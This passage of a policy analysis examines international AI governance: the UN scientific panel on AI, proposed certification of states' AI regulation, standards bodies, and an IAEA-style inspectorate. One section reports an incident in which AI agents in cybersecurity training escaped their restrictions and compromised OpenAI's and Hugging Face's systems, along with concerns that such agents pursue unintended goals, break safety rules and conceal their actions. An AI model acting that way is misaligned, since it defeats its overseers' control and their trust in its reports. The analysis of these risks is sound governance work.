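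The panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence. It does not know whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy, or how AI will affect employment. How much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons is poorly understood, and there is little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work. The list is close to the research agenda that Ho and colleagues wanted a commission to write, and a government could use it to decide what research to fund.

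*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises even the report's definition of AI, arguing that it obscures the people who design and train AI systems more than earlier definitions from the OECD and the European Union did. The 2023 paper suggested that a common language could help a commission combine research from different fields. It may well do so, but choosing the words also means deciding who is responsible, and experts will disagree about that too.

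On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident between May and July. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel used both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, and wider research.

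*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot count on steering an autonomous AI system, limiting what it does or shutting it down. The panel's immediate lesson is that the people responsible had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern is that agents trained with today's methods may develop goals that nobody gave them, break safety rules they have understood, and hide what they have done. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

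Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel drew the wrong lesson. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that focusing on the agents' goals shifts the blame from the company to the software. They would rely more on corporate liability, which does not depend on contested claims about catastrophe. The criticism is partly fair, because the panel treats the neglected security as the lesser of its two concerns. But a court that holds OpenAI liable may not find out whether the same training methods produce the same behaviour at other companies, which governments also need to know.

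The brief follows the rule against prescribing policy. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options without recommending any. But the panel's preliminary report comes close to recommending a UN-based platform, which it calls "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. That favours the UN, which provides the panel's secretariat.

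### How the panel compares with the IPCC

The two bodies differ on most points that matter for speed and independence, although the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare them.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experts | Governments nominate them | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
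| Writing the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | The panel itself |
| Approving the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | No approval by governments or the UN |
| Time for one assessment | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |

The panel works fast. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and published the preliminary report less than four months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The thematic brief came out about two months after the events it describes. This pace suits the subject. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, the length would double at least ten times during an IPCC cycle, and between one and three times before the panel's next annual report, due in May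 2027.

Almost seventeen months passed between the agreement to create the panel and the appointment of its members, which was longer than it took to write the report. A government that wanted advice in 2024 or 2025 had to get it from the *International AI Safety Report* or from its own experts.

The speed has also lowered the quality of the panel's work. The preliminary report has 386 numbered references, including several duplicates, which is a small fraction of the literature behind the IPCC volume. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. In an earlier critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on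 evidence from developers for its claims about AI's capabilities. In these respects, the panel has so far been closer to the nimble advisory body that Ho and colleagues described than to the IPCC.

### How independent the panel is

On paper, the panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC. The resolution contains no approval step, and the UN's FAQ states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, although Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could filter them. Members have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

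Governments still have some indirect power over the panel. It depends on voluntary contributions, and its first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates its secretariat, although Oweke writes that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to draw on the wider UN system. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms at a review in 2027. If the panel expects governments to decide its future, it may hesitate to embarrass them, even if they don't edit its reports.

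The panel's independence from industry is harder to judge because too little is public. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found that the preliminary report named the donors without giving amounts or conditions, included no declarations of members' interests, and did not explain how the panel chose its topics or handled disagreement. They said none of this was evidence of capture. They do not oppose the idea of a panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended it.

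The IPCC does not publish individual declarations either. A standing committee reviews them in confidence, while the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database. The agency's stricter practice seems right for the AI panel because some panel members work for companies with a direct interest in the findings. The panel could also easily publish its working methods. Britain asked for this on the day the members were appointed, urging them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, so readers cannot tell which findings divided the panel or how many members disagreed.

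### Whether any government has acted on the findings

It is not clear that any government has yet based a decision on the panel's findings, and the resolution does not oblige governments to respond to them. The panel did release its preliminary report days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance, though, and Guterres urged leaders to use it to act "together, and without delay", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the thematic brief appeared.

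The American order that blocked two Anthropic models could not have been based on the panel's reports, because it came in June 2026, before the panel had published anything. The American government had also voted against the panel's appointment. By early December the preliminary report was five months old and the brief less than three, which is little time for a government to turn a scientific finding into a rule. The 2027 review may give a better indication of whether governments use the panel's findings, because by then they will have had two annual reports.

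## The case for international standards and the certification of states

A government that accepts a scientific panel's findings still has to turn them into rules for companies. The Advanced AI Governance Organization, the second of the four institutions in the 2023 paper, would help with this. Its first objective is to get more countries to regulate advanced AI and to make their rules compatible. The paper only outlined the organisation, but a month later Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out a version in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge whether a country regulates AI properly. Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek its approval.

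Robert Trager, Allison Carnegie and Lewis Ho co-wrote both papers. Two of their nine other co-authors on the August report worked at Microsoft, which would have to comply with the resulting rules.

### What standards do for a regulator

Ho and colleagues give three ways international standards would spread safety rules. Standards save national regulators work, because a ministry with few AI specialists does not have to find out for itself which tests a developer should run before releasing a model. They also put pressure on governments, which may have to explain why they ignore a published standard. And they make later international agreements easier to negotiate, because the parties already share some definitions and procedures.

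Common standards would also reduce the friction that differing national rules cause for trade. Ho and colleagues expect that future rules may limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly. If so, poorer countries would need practical help to meet the common standards, which could otherwise cut them off from the technology.

Saving regulators work is probably the most dependable of the three benefits, because it needs no enforcement. A government that already wants to regulate will use a good standard if offered one. Pressure is much less dependable when a government thinks it can gain an advantage by being lax. For those cases, Trager and colleagues looked to aviation, shipping and finance, where countries face consequences for poor regulation even though no international body can punish them directly.

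### How ICAO, the IMO and FATF work

ICAO, a UN agency, audits each state's system for overseeing aviation against its minimum standards and publishes the results. It does not license pilots or ground aircraft. Its auditors cover five areas of regulation, such as aviation legislation, and three areas of implementation, such as licensing. If they doubt that a state can properly supervise its airlines or airports, they may record a "Significant Safety Concern".

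Other states can penalise a government that falls short of ICAO standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign governments meet them, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its government does not. The FAA assesses the government's ability to oversee aviation, not individual airlines, so a careful airline can lose its American routes because of poor government oversight. This presumably gives the airline a strong reason to lobby for better oversight at home. China recognises foreign crew licences and airworthiness certificates only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

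Countries that fail an audit can also get help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train people, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses.

The IMO has a similar audit scheme for shipping but no enforcement powers of its own. If a state stops complying with important standards, other countries can refuse its ships entry to their ports or detain them there. Even a ship from a compliant state may face expensive inspections and delays if it has used the ports of a non-compliant one. Shipowners therefore have a reason to avoid those ports, and the governments responsible for them lose business.

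FATF looks more closely at how a state behaves. It checks a country's laws against 40 recommendations and assesses whether the authorities achieve 11 "immediate outcomes". An audit of the law alone would miss a country that has an excellent law against money laundering but never prosecutes anyone under it. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list.

Trager and colleagues think the record of these bodies shows that a similar system is feasible for AI. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% to 76%. Neither figure isolates the effect of the international body. Aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years, and Trager and colleagues credit much of aviation's safety to national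 regulators, airlines and airports. The FATF figure measures compliance with rules, and they concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result.

### What the IAIO would certify

The IAIO would apply the same approach to AI, in what the report calls jurisdictional certification. It would work with national regulators to develop minimum standards, then judge whether each state had put them into law and could reliably enforce them. Like FATF, it would probably look at results as well as laws. National regulators, not the IAIO, would remain responsible for certifying companies and individual models.

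The authors sketch one possible set of standards, under which every certified country would have to require three kinds of licence.

| Who or what needs a licence | Example of a threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) | Tell the regulator beforehand about the data, training procedure and hardware; have the risks evaluated; prevent unauthorised copying |
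| A company that trains large models | A set amount of computing power | Show that its systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; document past compliance |
| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Turn away unlicensed companies and projects; account for all chips bought; report customers who train frontier models |

The three licences reinforce each other. A company that tried to train a large model in secret would need a data centre operator willing to risk its own licence. Legislators would also make companies liable for certain harms, because existing law may not let victims sue. In the United States, for example, victims may struggle even to establish the right to bring a case.

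Many countries could not run such a system alone. The IAIO would offer to monitor companies on a government's behalf, while the government kept the power to punish violations. This would save a small country the cost of building a technical agency and keeping it up to date, and might let it enter the market for certified AI sooner. The IAIO could also keep a register of specialised AI chips and their owners, which would help it judge whether a state was telling the truth about its industry.

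The standards and certification would apply only to civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except systems built under the direct authority of a state for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. They argue for starting there because companies were building most of the leading systems. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the federal government invested about $3 billion. Governments were already discussing civilian rules, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Civilian monitoring might also provide techniques and experience for a later military agreement.

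Separating civilian from military AI makes the proposal more acceptable to governments, but it leaves a large gap. A government could take a project out of the IAIO's reach by moving it to the defence ministry. A country that fears a rival's military AI would also learn little from the rival's certificate, even if both armies used technology that civilian companies had developed.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

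Certificates would matter because uncertified countries would face trade restrictions. Participating states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Under the proposal, these export controls could borrow from the groups of states that already coordinate controls on missile technology and on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Members of such groups often agree not to undercut each other, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another. A country would need a certificate to get chips, but a certificate would not guarantee them, since governments also restrict chip sales for other reasons.

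In the weaker version of the scheme, the IAIO publishes its verdicts and each state decides whether to restrict trade. In the stronger version, states get some time to prepare, then must write the trade restrictions into their own law or lose their certificates.

Suppose Arvonia, Belmark and Corland are all certified. Arvonia then fails an audit because its regulator has licensed several untested models. Belmark and Corland both buy AI services from Arvonia, and switching suppliers would cost each of them $200 million a year. Belmark cuts off the trade, while Corland keeps buying.

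Under the weaker version, Corland does better than Belmark. It saves $200 million, and if Belmark's ban persuades Arvonia to fix its regulator, Corland will be safer without paying anything. This is the usual free-rider problem with enforcing international agreements. Belmark can make the same calculation and may decide to keep buying too, and then Arvonia has no reason to change.

Under the stronger version, auditors also check whether Corland enforces the ban. Suppose Corland sells $3 billion of AI services a year to other certified countries, and cutting off trade with Arvonia would cost it $200 million. If Corland thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that continuing to trade would lose it its certificate and those sales, its expected loss is $300 million. It therefore does better to cut Arvonia off, as it would at any chance above one in fifteen.

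Corland could still try to get the rule changed, but it would have to win over other members first. Trager and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the usual logic, in which somebody has to organise the punishment of a rule-breaker and everyone would prefer that somebody else did it. Here enforcement is the default, and states that want to avoid it have to organise.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If Corland bought a lot of AI but sold only $100 million of it abroad, losing its export market would never outweigh the $200 million, and only the threat to its chip supply might change its mind. A country with a very large market would be even harder to discipline, because the other members would lose so much by cutting it off that it could reasonably doubt they would do it.

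The report acknowledges that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow, and the stronger agreement could shrink to the weaker one or collapse. It also says the stronger version would probably take more political will to launch. It notes that compulsory enforcement through domestic law has worked well in parts of maritime regulation, and cites research suggesting that treaties with trade provisions achieve more than most. But the mechanism mainly keeps members compliant once most large markets have joined, and it is much less clear why the first large markets would join.

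### Who would run it, and who would see the secrets

The permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly agree about aviation safety and keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They agree much less about AI, so Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN. It could instead be a public-private partnership or, as in their summary of the regime, an independent non-profit. One model for a non-profit is ICANN, which manages the internet's domain name system. ICANN has been effective, but critics, including governments that want more influence over it, complain that it lacks legitimate oversight.

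The proposal for the IAIO's board draws on the IAEA, which reserves seats for the ten states that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAIO could do the same for AI, giving leading states a greater say and letting newcomers gain one as they catch up. The board would also include technical experts, civil-society groups and states without frontier developers. This seems a sensible compromise, because leading states may stay out of a body they cannot influence, and other countries have little reason to accept rules that the leaders have written for themselves.

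The need to protect trade secrets influences the design even more. To tell whether a model is safe, an evaluator may need to know how the developer trained it and what happens inside it. If an international body collected this information about every leading company, its staff might leak it, or a rival state might steal it. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Under the IAIO, each national regulator would therefore examine the companies in its own country and act as a "firewall", passing on only what the auditors needed to assess the regulator itself.

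Some secrets could get through the firewall because standards depend on technical knowledge. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. The threshold for a licence should then fall, but if the company's government explains why, it may reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest several measures that they expect to help without fully solving the problem. Regulators could estimate efficiency from the computing power a model used and its test results, without seeing the algorithm. The IAIO could accept a recommended standard without the technical explanation, though other states might find it less convincing. It could also copy the precautions that the IAEA adopted for intelligence reports after the 1991 Gulf War, when it became clear that Iraq had hidden nuclear sites. These include nondisclosure agreements, private briefings for the director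 general, and access for only a few staff.

The firewall also has a drawback that the report plays down. To make the case for international monitoring of companies, it quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's inspections to lift inspections, which people trust less when the owner carries them out. But the report expects the states with the most advanced companies to monitor those companies themselves, so the most important inspections would have the same weakness. An audit of the regulator would catch a missing law or an understaffed agency, but it might well miss a regulator that quietly protected a national champion. This is one reason why some people want international inspectors inside data centres.

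### Tracing AI through trade

The trade restrictions depend on customs officers or regulators being able to tell where a product's AI came from. Origin is fairly easy to establish in aviation and shipping, because aircraft have to land, ships have to dock, and both are registered in a particular country. AI is much harder to trace. A phone may contain code that a model wrote, and an engineer may have used a chatbot while designing a washing machine. But the regime, as summarized in the report, would require developers to train "any AI involved in product development" in a certified jurisdiction.

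Trager and colleagues discuss how the timber trade handles a similar difficulty. A certified plank looks just like an uncertified one, so the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies responsibly managed forests, has auditors check every company that handles the wood on its way to market. Techniques also exist for marking digital files and showing whether anyone has altered them. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to keep evolving. They add that regulators can rely on each other's standards, and that it is almost impossible to see what happens in a global supply chain unless they do. Even with all these measures, an importer couldn't tell whether the washing machine's designer had used an uncertified chatbot.

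A narrower ban that covered only AI models and services would be more practical. Regulators could usually identify the seller, and developers would still lose foreign customers if their country failed an audit. The wider ban might do little for safety, since using an unlicensed model to help design a product such as a washing machine does not make the product dangerous.

The narrower ban would also be easier to defend in trade law. In their appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the main World Trade Organization agreements let states restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. They assume that these agreements apply to AI, which is debatable. A restriction may also have to pass a "necessity test", which considers four things:

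- how important the interest is that the state wants to protect;
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it;
- how severely the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* argues that AI's risks easily satisfy the first condition, and that the importance of protecting people would help to justify a severe restriction. Whether a measure met the second and fourth conditions would depend on its design. International standards from an IAIO would help, because the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade treats such standards as the main basis for national requirements. But banning every product made with uncertified AI at any stage of production would contribute little to safety and restrict a great deal of trade, and banning the AI services themselves would be an obvious alternative.

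### Open-weight models and slow standards

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. An import ban can stop a company from selling such a model, but it can do little about copies that people download. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so many more people can do it.

The report proposes acting early. Only a few companies could train frontier models in 2023, and they needed many chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because two people cannot use the same chip at once. Licences would let regulators intervene before and during training, and export controls would make it difficult to train a comparable model in an uncertified country. This approach is reasonable for models that do not exist yet, but it fails if a country outside the system already has enough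 chips, or if better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Withdrawing a country's certificate also will not recall a dangerous model that its developers have already released.

Ho and colleagues also warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow, particularly when many kinds of organisation take part, while AI changes quickly and unpredictably. Models that were at the frontier a year earlier may be outdated and widely available, so even the choice of which systems to regulate needs frequent review. They suggest that the proposed organisation work with faster expert bodies, and that small groups of states deal with urgent risks first.

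Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO could be quick if it had a private or mixed structure, revised its standards regularly, and required national regulators to be able to respond just as fast. They wanted governments to settle the structure of the regime within six months of a global summit. They cite the convention that created ICAO as a precedent, since 52 governments negotiated it in about a month in 1944. But the six months were only for agreeing on the structure, and writing the standards is a separate task.

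### Agreeing on the minimum

Trager and colleagues propose certification only "when sufficient international consensus exists" on a standard, but they don't ask for identical laws. Each state could meet the minimum in whatever way suited its legal system, and the European Union, the United States and China could keep their different approaches to privacy, for example. The IAIO would begin with threats to public safety, where Trager and colleagues think states have the most in common.

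If worldwide agreement proved too difficult, a smaller group of aligned countries could start and let others join later. Such a group could act sooner, and its members would trust each other more with sensitive information. But both papers note that countries left out at the beginning may see the rules as illegitimate and be harder to recruit. The August report adds that a group could apply stricter rules among its members on top of a global minimum.

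The paper also presumed that the leading AI states had begun to regulate, and that licensing and liability systems would probably emerge in the following years. This was only partly right, given the Trump administration's preference for voluntary measures. An auditor can compare different national laws with a common minimum, but there is little to certify in a country that leaves the matter to its companies. The IAIO would then have to either fail the United States, home to several leading developers, or lower its minimum to almost nothing. Such a country might not want to join, and even if it did, it would first have to pass a law.

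### What exists in 2026

Three international efforts cover parts of what Trager and colleagues proposed, but they deal with organisations and models, and none certifies states.

The most formal work on AI standards is by ISO and IEC, whose joint committee on AI dates from 2017, according to ISO. Their standard ISO/IEC 42001, which was still in development when the August report came out, covers AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. In July 2025 they published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems, to make sure that auditors are competent and rigorous enough (ISO, 2025). The certificates go to organisations that provide, develop or use AI (IEC, 2025). This resembles the system for timber more than the one for aviation, because independent auditors assess companies and another body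 sets requirements for the auditors. A company can therefore get a certificate even if its government has no AI law.

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, is less demanding of companies. It produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD created a framework for organisations to report how they follow the code. *Inside AI risk management* counts 25 reports published in 2025 and another 31 submitted between June and September 2026. The second batch came after the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework on 28 May 2026. More than 50 organisations had promised to use it (OECD, 2026).

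The reports make companies' practices easier to compare, but the OECD publishes each one in full without verifying it, and it states that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code. By late November 2026 the list included reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea, but none from a Chinese organisation. A regulator could learn from the reports how companies describe their safety work, but an IAIO auditor would need to know whether those descriptions were true.

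The third effort is a network of government institutes that test AI systems. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

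In July 2026 the network announced its first guidance on best practice, for independent organisations that evaluate AI. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities, and keep results comparable. Comparable results matter because an international standard would be of little use if two countries could test the same model and get different answers because they used different settings.

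The network has also run into the problem of what to keep secret. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test data on chemical and biological weapons. Like the firewall in the IAIO's design, this is meant to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but it limits what outsiders can check.

The first guidance took about twenty months, although the network had only ten members and did not have to negotiate a treaty. The next round will focus particularly on AI agents.

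The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describe themselves as "technical organisations" in their founding mission statement (2024). They can agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but each government decides whether a developer has to run the test and what happens if the model fails.

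## The case for an inspection agency like the IAEA

The government institutes that test AI models can agree on methods, but they cannot find out whether a rival country is secretly training a model that breaks the rules. Monitoring compliance, the second objective of the proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization, would address this problem. It is among the most demanding jobs proposed for an international AI body, because outsiders would have to examine the data centres of companies and perhaps of governments.

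### How closely to look

Ho and colleagues rank monitoring methods by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is self-reporting by governments and companies, which might, for example, register every large training run, the computation in which a developer produces a model from data. Registration takes little effort and lets honest governments show what they are doing, but a government that wants to cheat can leave a run off the list.

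Audits of national regulators, such as those by ICAO and FATF or the ones planned for the IAIO, are somewhat more intrusive. In the most intrusive approach, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them. Ho and colleagues call this "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards" and report that some observers have asked whether it might become necessary, but they do not recommend it.

Ho and colleagues expect the hardest problems to come with agreements that limit what states themselves develop, such as arms control treaties. A government may fear both that its rivals will cheat and that foreign inspectors will learn its secrets. Closer inspection reduces the first fear but increases the second. They point out that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail. The Chemical Weapons Convention got its inspections after hard bargaining, while the Biological Weapons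 Convention still has none.

### What the IAEA does

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, and inspectors check these declarations against the material. For example, a fuel plant that starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 150 should have 1,050 left. If the inspectors find only 1,020, the plant has to explain the missing 30 kilograms, because someone may have taken them for a weapon. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

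If the IAEA's board concludes that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that year. It had reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea later announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb.

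The IAEA's early inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency was founded in 1957, and the model agreement on inspections came about thirteen years later. Inspectors now also interview scientists and other staff.

The NPT does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries furthest ahead in AI, which goes well beyond what the nuclear regime achieved.

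### Who has asked for an AI inspectorate

OpenAI's founders proposed international oversight of AI in 2023 because they thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The oversight would apply to "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold", as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. "Compute" means computing power. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* adds that energy use was another possible measure.

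The authority OpenAI's founders described would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a company deployed a system and set security requirements. The IAEA has no comparable power over civilian reactors, which national regulators license. The founders' proposal combined an inspectorate with an international regulator, and the comparison with the IAEA supports only the inspectorate.

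In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to the headline of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). She explained her reasons in an interview with the news agency AFP. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report of the interview, she believed that the world was close to a third world war, in which AI would be a threat alongside nuclear weapons. She also said that people did not control AI's development because they were becoming dependent on it, and that the United States and China had to reach an agreement.

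A-Baki, who did not propose an inspection agency, acknowledged that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem. It would also be a problem for any AI agency that copied the IAEA's final step of reporting violators to the Council.

Guterres favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA in June 2023, but he was less specific in November 2026. At an AI safety summit in Barbados, he called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year and suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate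 and verify risks" and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An inspection agency would fit that description, but so would several weaker arrangements. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push for any of them.

### An agency for projects and a treaty for chips

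In a paper dated September 2024 that appeared online in July 2025, Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes in much more detail what an IAEA for AI might do. He proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It would monitor individual companies and data centres rather than judge states as the IAIO would, though Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

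He pairs the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that do not meet IAEA safeguards. Members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could not easily get around the restrictions by stockpiling, because chips go out of date quickly.

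The argument for controlling chips is strong in theory. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in a few countries, all American allies. The most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would leave nearly all ordinary electronics unaffected.

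Belfield answers three common objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that states disagree about the risks, and he replies that tests of new models will produce evidence. The second is that software is intangible, and he replies that training it requires expensive equipment and a lot of energy. The third is that the IAEA has failed, and he replies that most assessments of it have been favorable. His second answer is the most convincing. The first may not settle the disagreement, because governments can accept the same test results and still differ over how much danger they will tolerate to stay ahead.

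The larger weakness is that the agency may not include China. Belfield thinks one made up of American allies is more likely, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese objections to existing export controls, and fears of espionage. Such an agency could reassure the United States about allies such as Britain and Japan, but it could provide little information about China, and competition with China is the usual argument against regulating American companies.

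The chips agreement would also extend export controls that China already resents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that export controls and technological blockades leave less room for cooperation. Belfield's fair reply is that his agreement would offer China a way to regain access to the chips, which the present controls do not. But like Trager and colleagues, he assumed that the leading countries would regulate AI at home. President Trump revoked one of the rules Belfield relied on, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025.

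### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

A government will accept inspections only if it prefers the agreement to a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary GovAI paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when it would. The title refers more to the bargain behind the NPT than to inspections. Under that bargain, countries gave up pursuing nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear technology.

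The model has two players, a leader and a laggard. Both are states, though the research may take place in companies they can influence. In each round, each player decides whether to pay for research, which may lead to a discovery but may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both players. After enough discoveries, one player reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither player knows how many discoveries this will take. After the race ends, the winner gains something every round and the loser loses something every round.

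Ordinary discoveries have value too. In one numerical case, each is worth 0.9 per round. The players split this value if both have the knowledge, and the leader keeps it all if the laggard lacks it. If the leader has made five discoveries and the laggard three, the leader earns 3.15 per round and the laggard 1.35. Sharing one more discovery would shift 0.45 per round from the leader to the laggard. Research lowers each player's payoff by 1 per round, and the failures it causes lower both players' payoffs by another 0.25 on average.

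Under the bargain, the leader shares an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same, and the laggard does no research. The leader never shares the final breakthrough. If either player breaks the agreement, both go back to what they would have done without it, which usually means racing. The leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and there are fewer failures because only one player is experimenting.

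Whether both players will accept a deal depends on the gap between them. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will stop competing, with or without a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If ordinary discoveries are worth more, even a distant laggard may keep going, and a leader with a long lead has little reason to share. A race is then avoidable only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the "Goldilocks" effect. In the numerical case, where the winner gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4, the deal holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to share nothing.

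Lowering the stakes can make agreement impossible. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, no gap allows a deal, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. Within limits, raising the stakes can make agreement possible, so leaders who see transformative AI as decisive might have more reason to make a deal.

The players also do not need perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager tried one version in which the laggard could do research in secret and another in which the leader could hide its discoveries. In both, the bargain still held under some conditions, for example when the breakthrough was likely to be far off. They add that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others would probably notice. If so, an inspectorate could be useful even if it missed some small violations.

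Paying the laggard to stay out would sometimes fail where sharing technology would work. The gap would keep growing until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the money at the start.

The history of the NPT gives the bargain some support. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty only after the superpowers added guarantees about civilian technology. Only nine of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so. Other causes contributed, including American and Soviet promises to protect allies. Stafford and Trager also cite studies that found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of the studies found that joining the NPT made this less likely.

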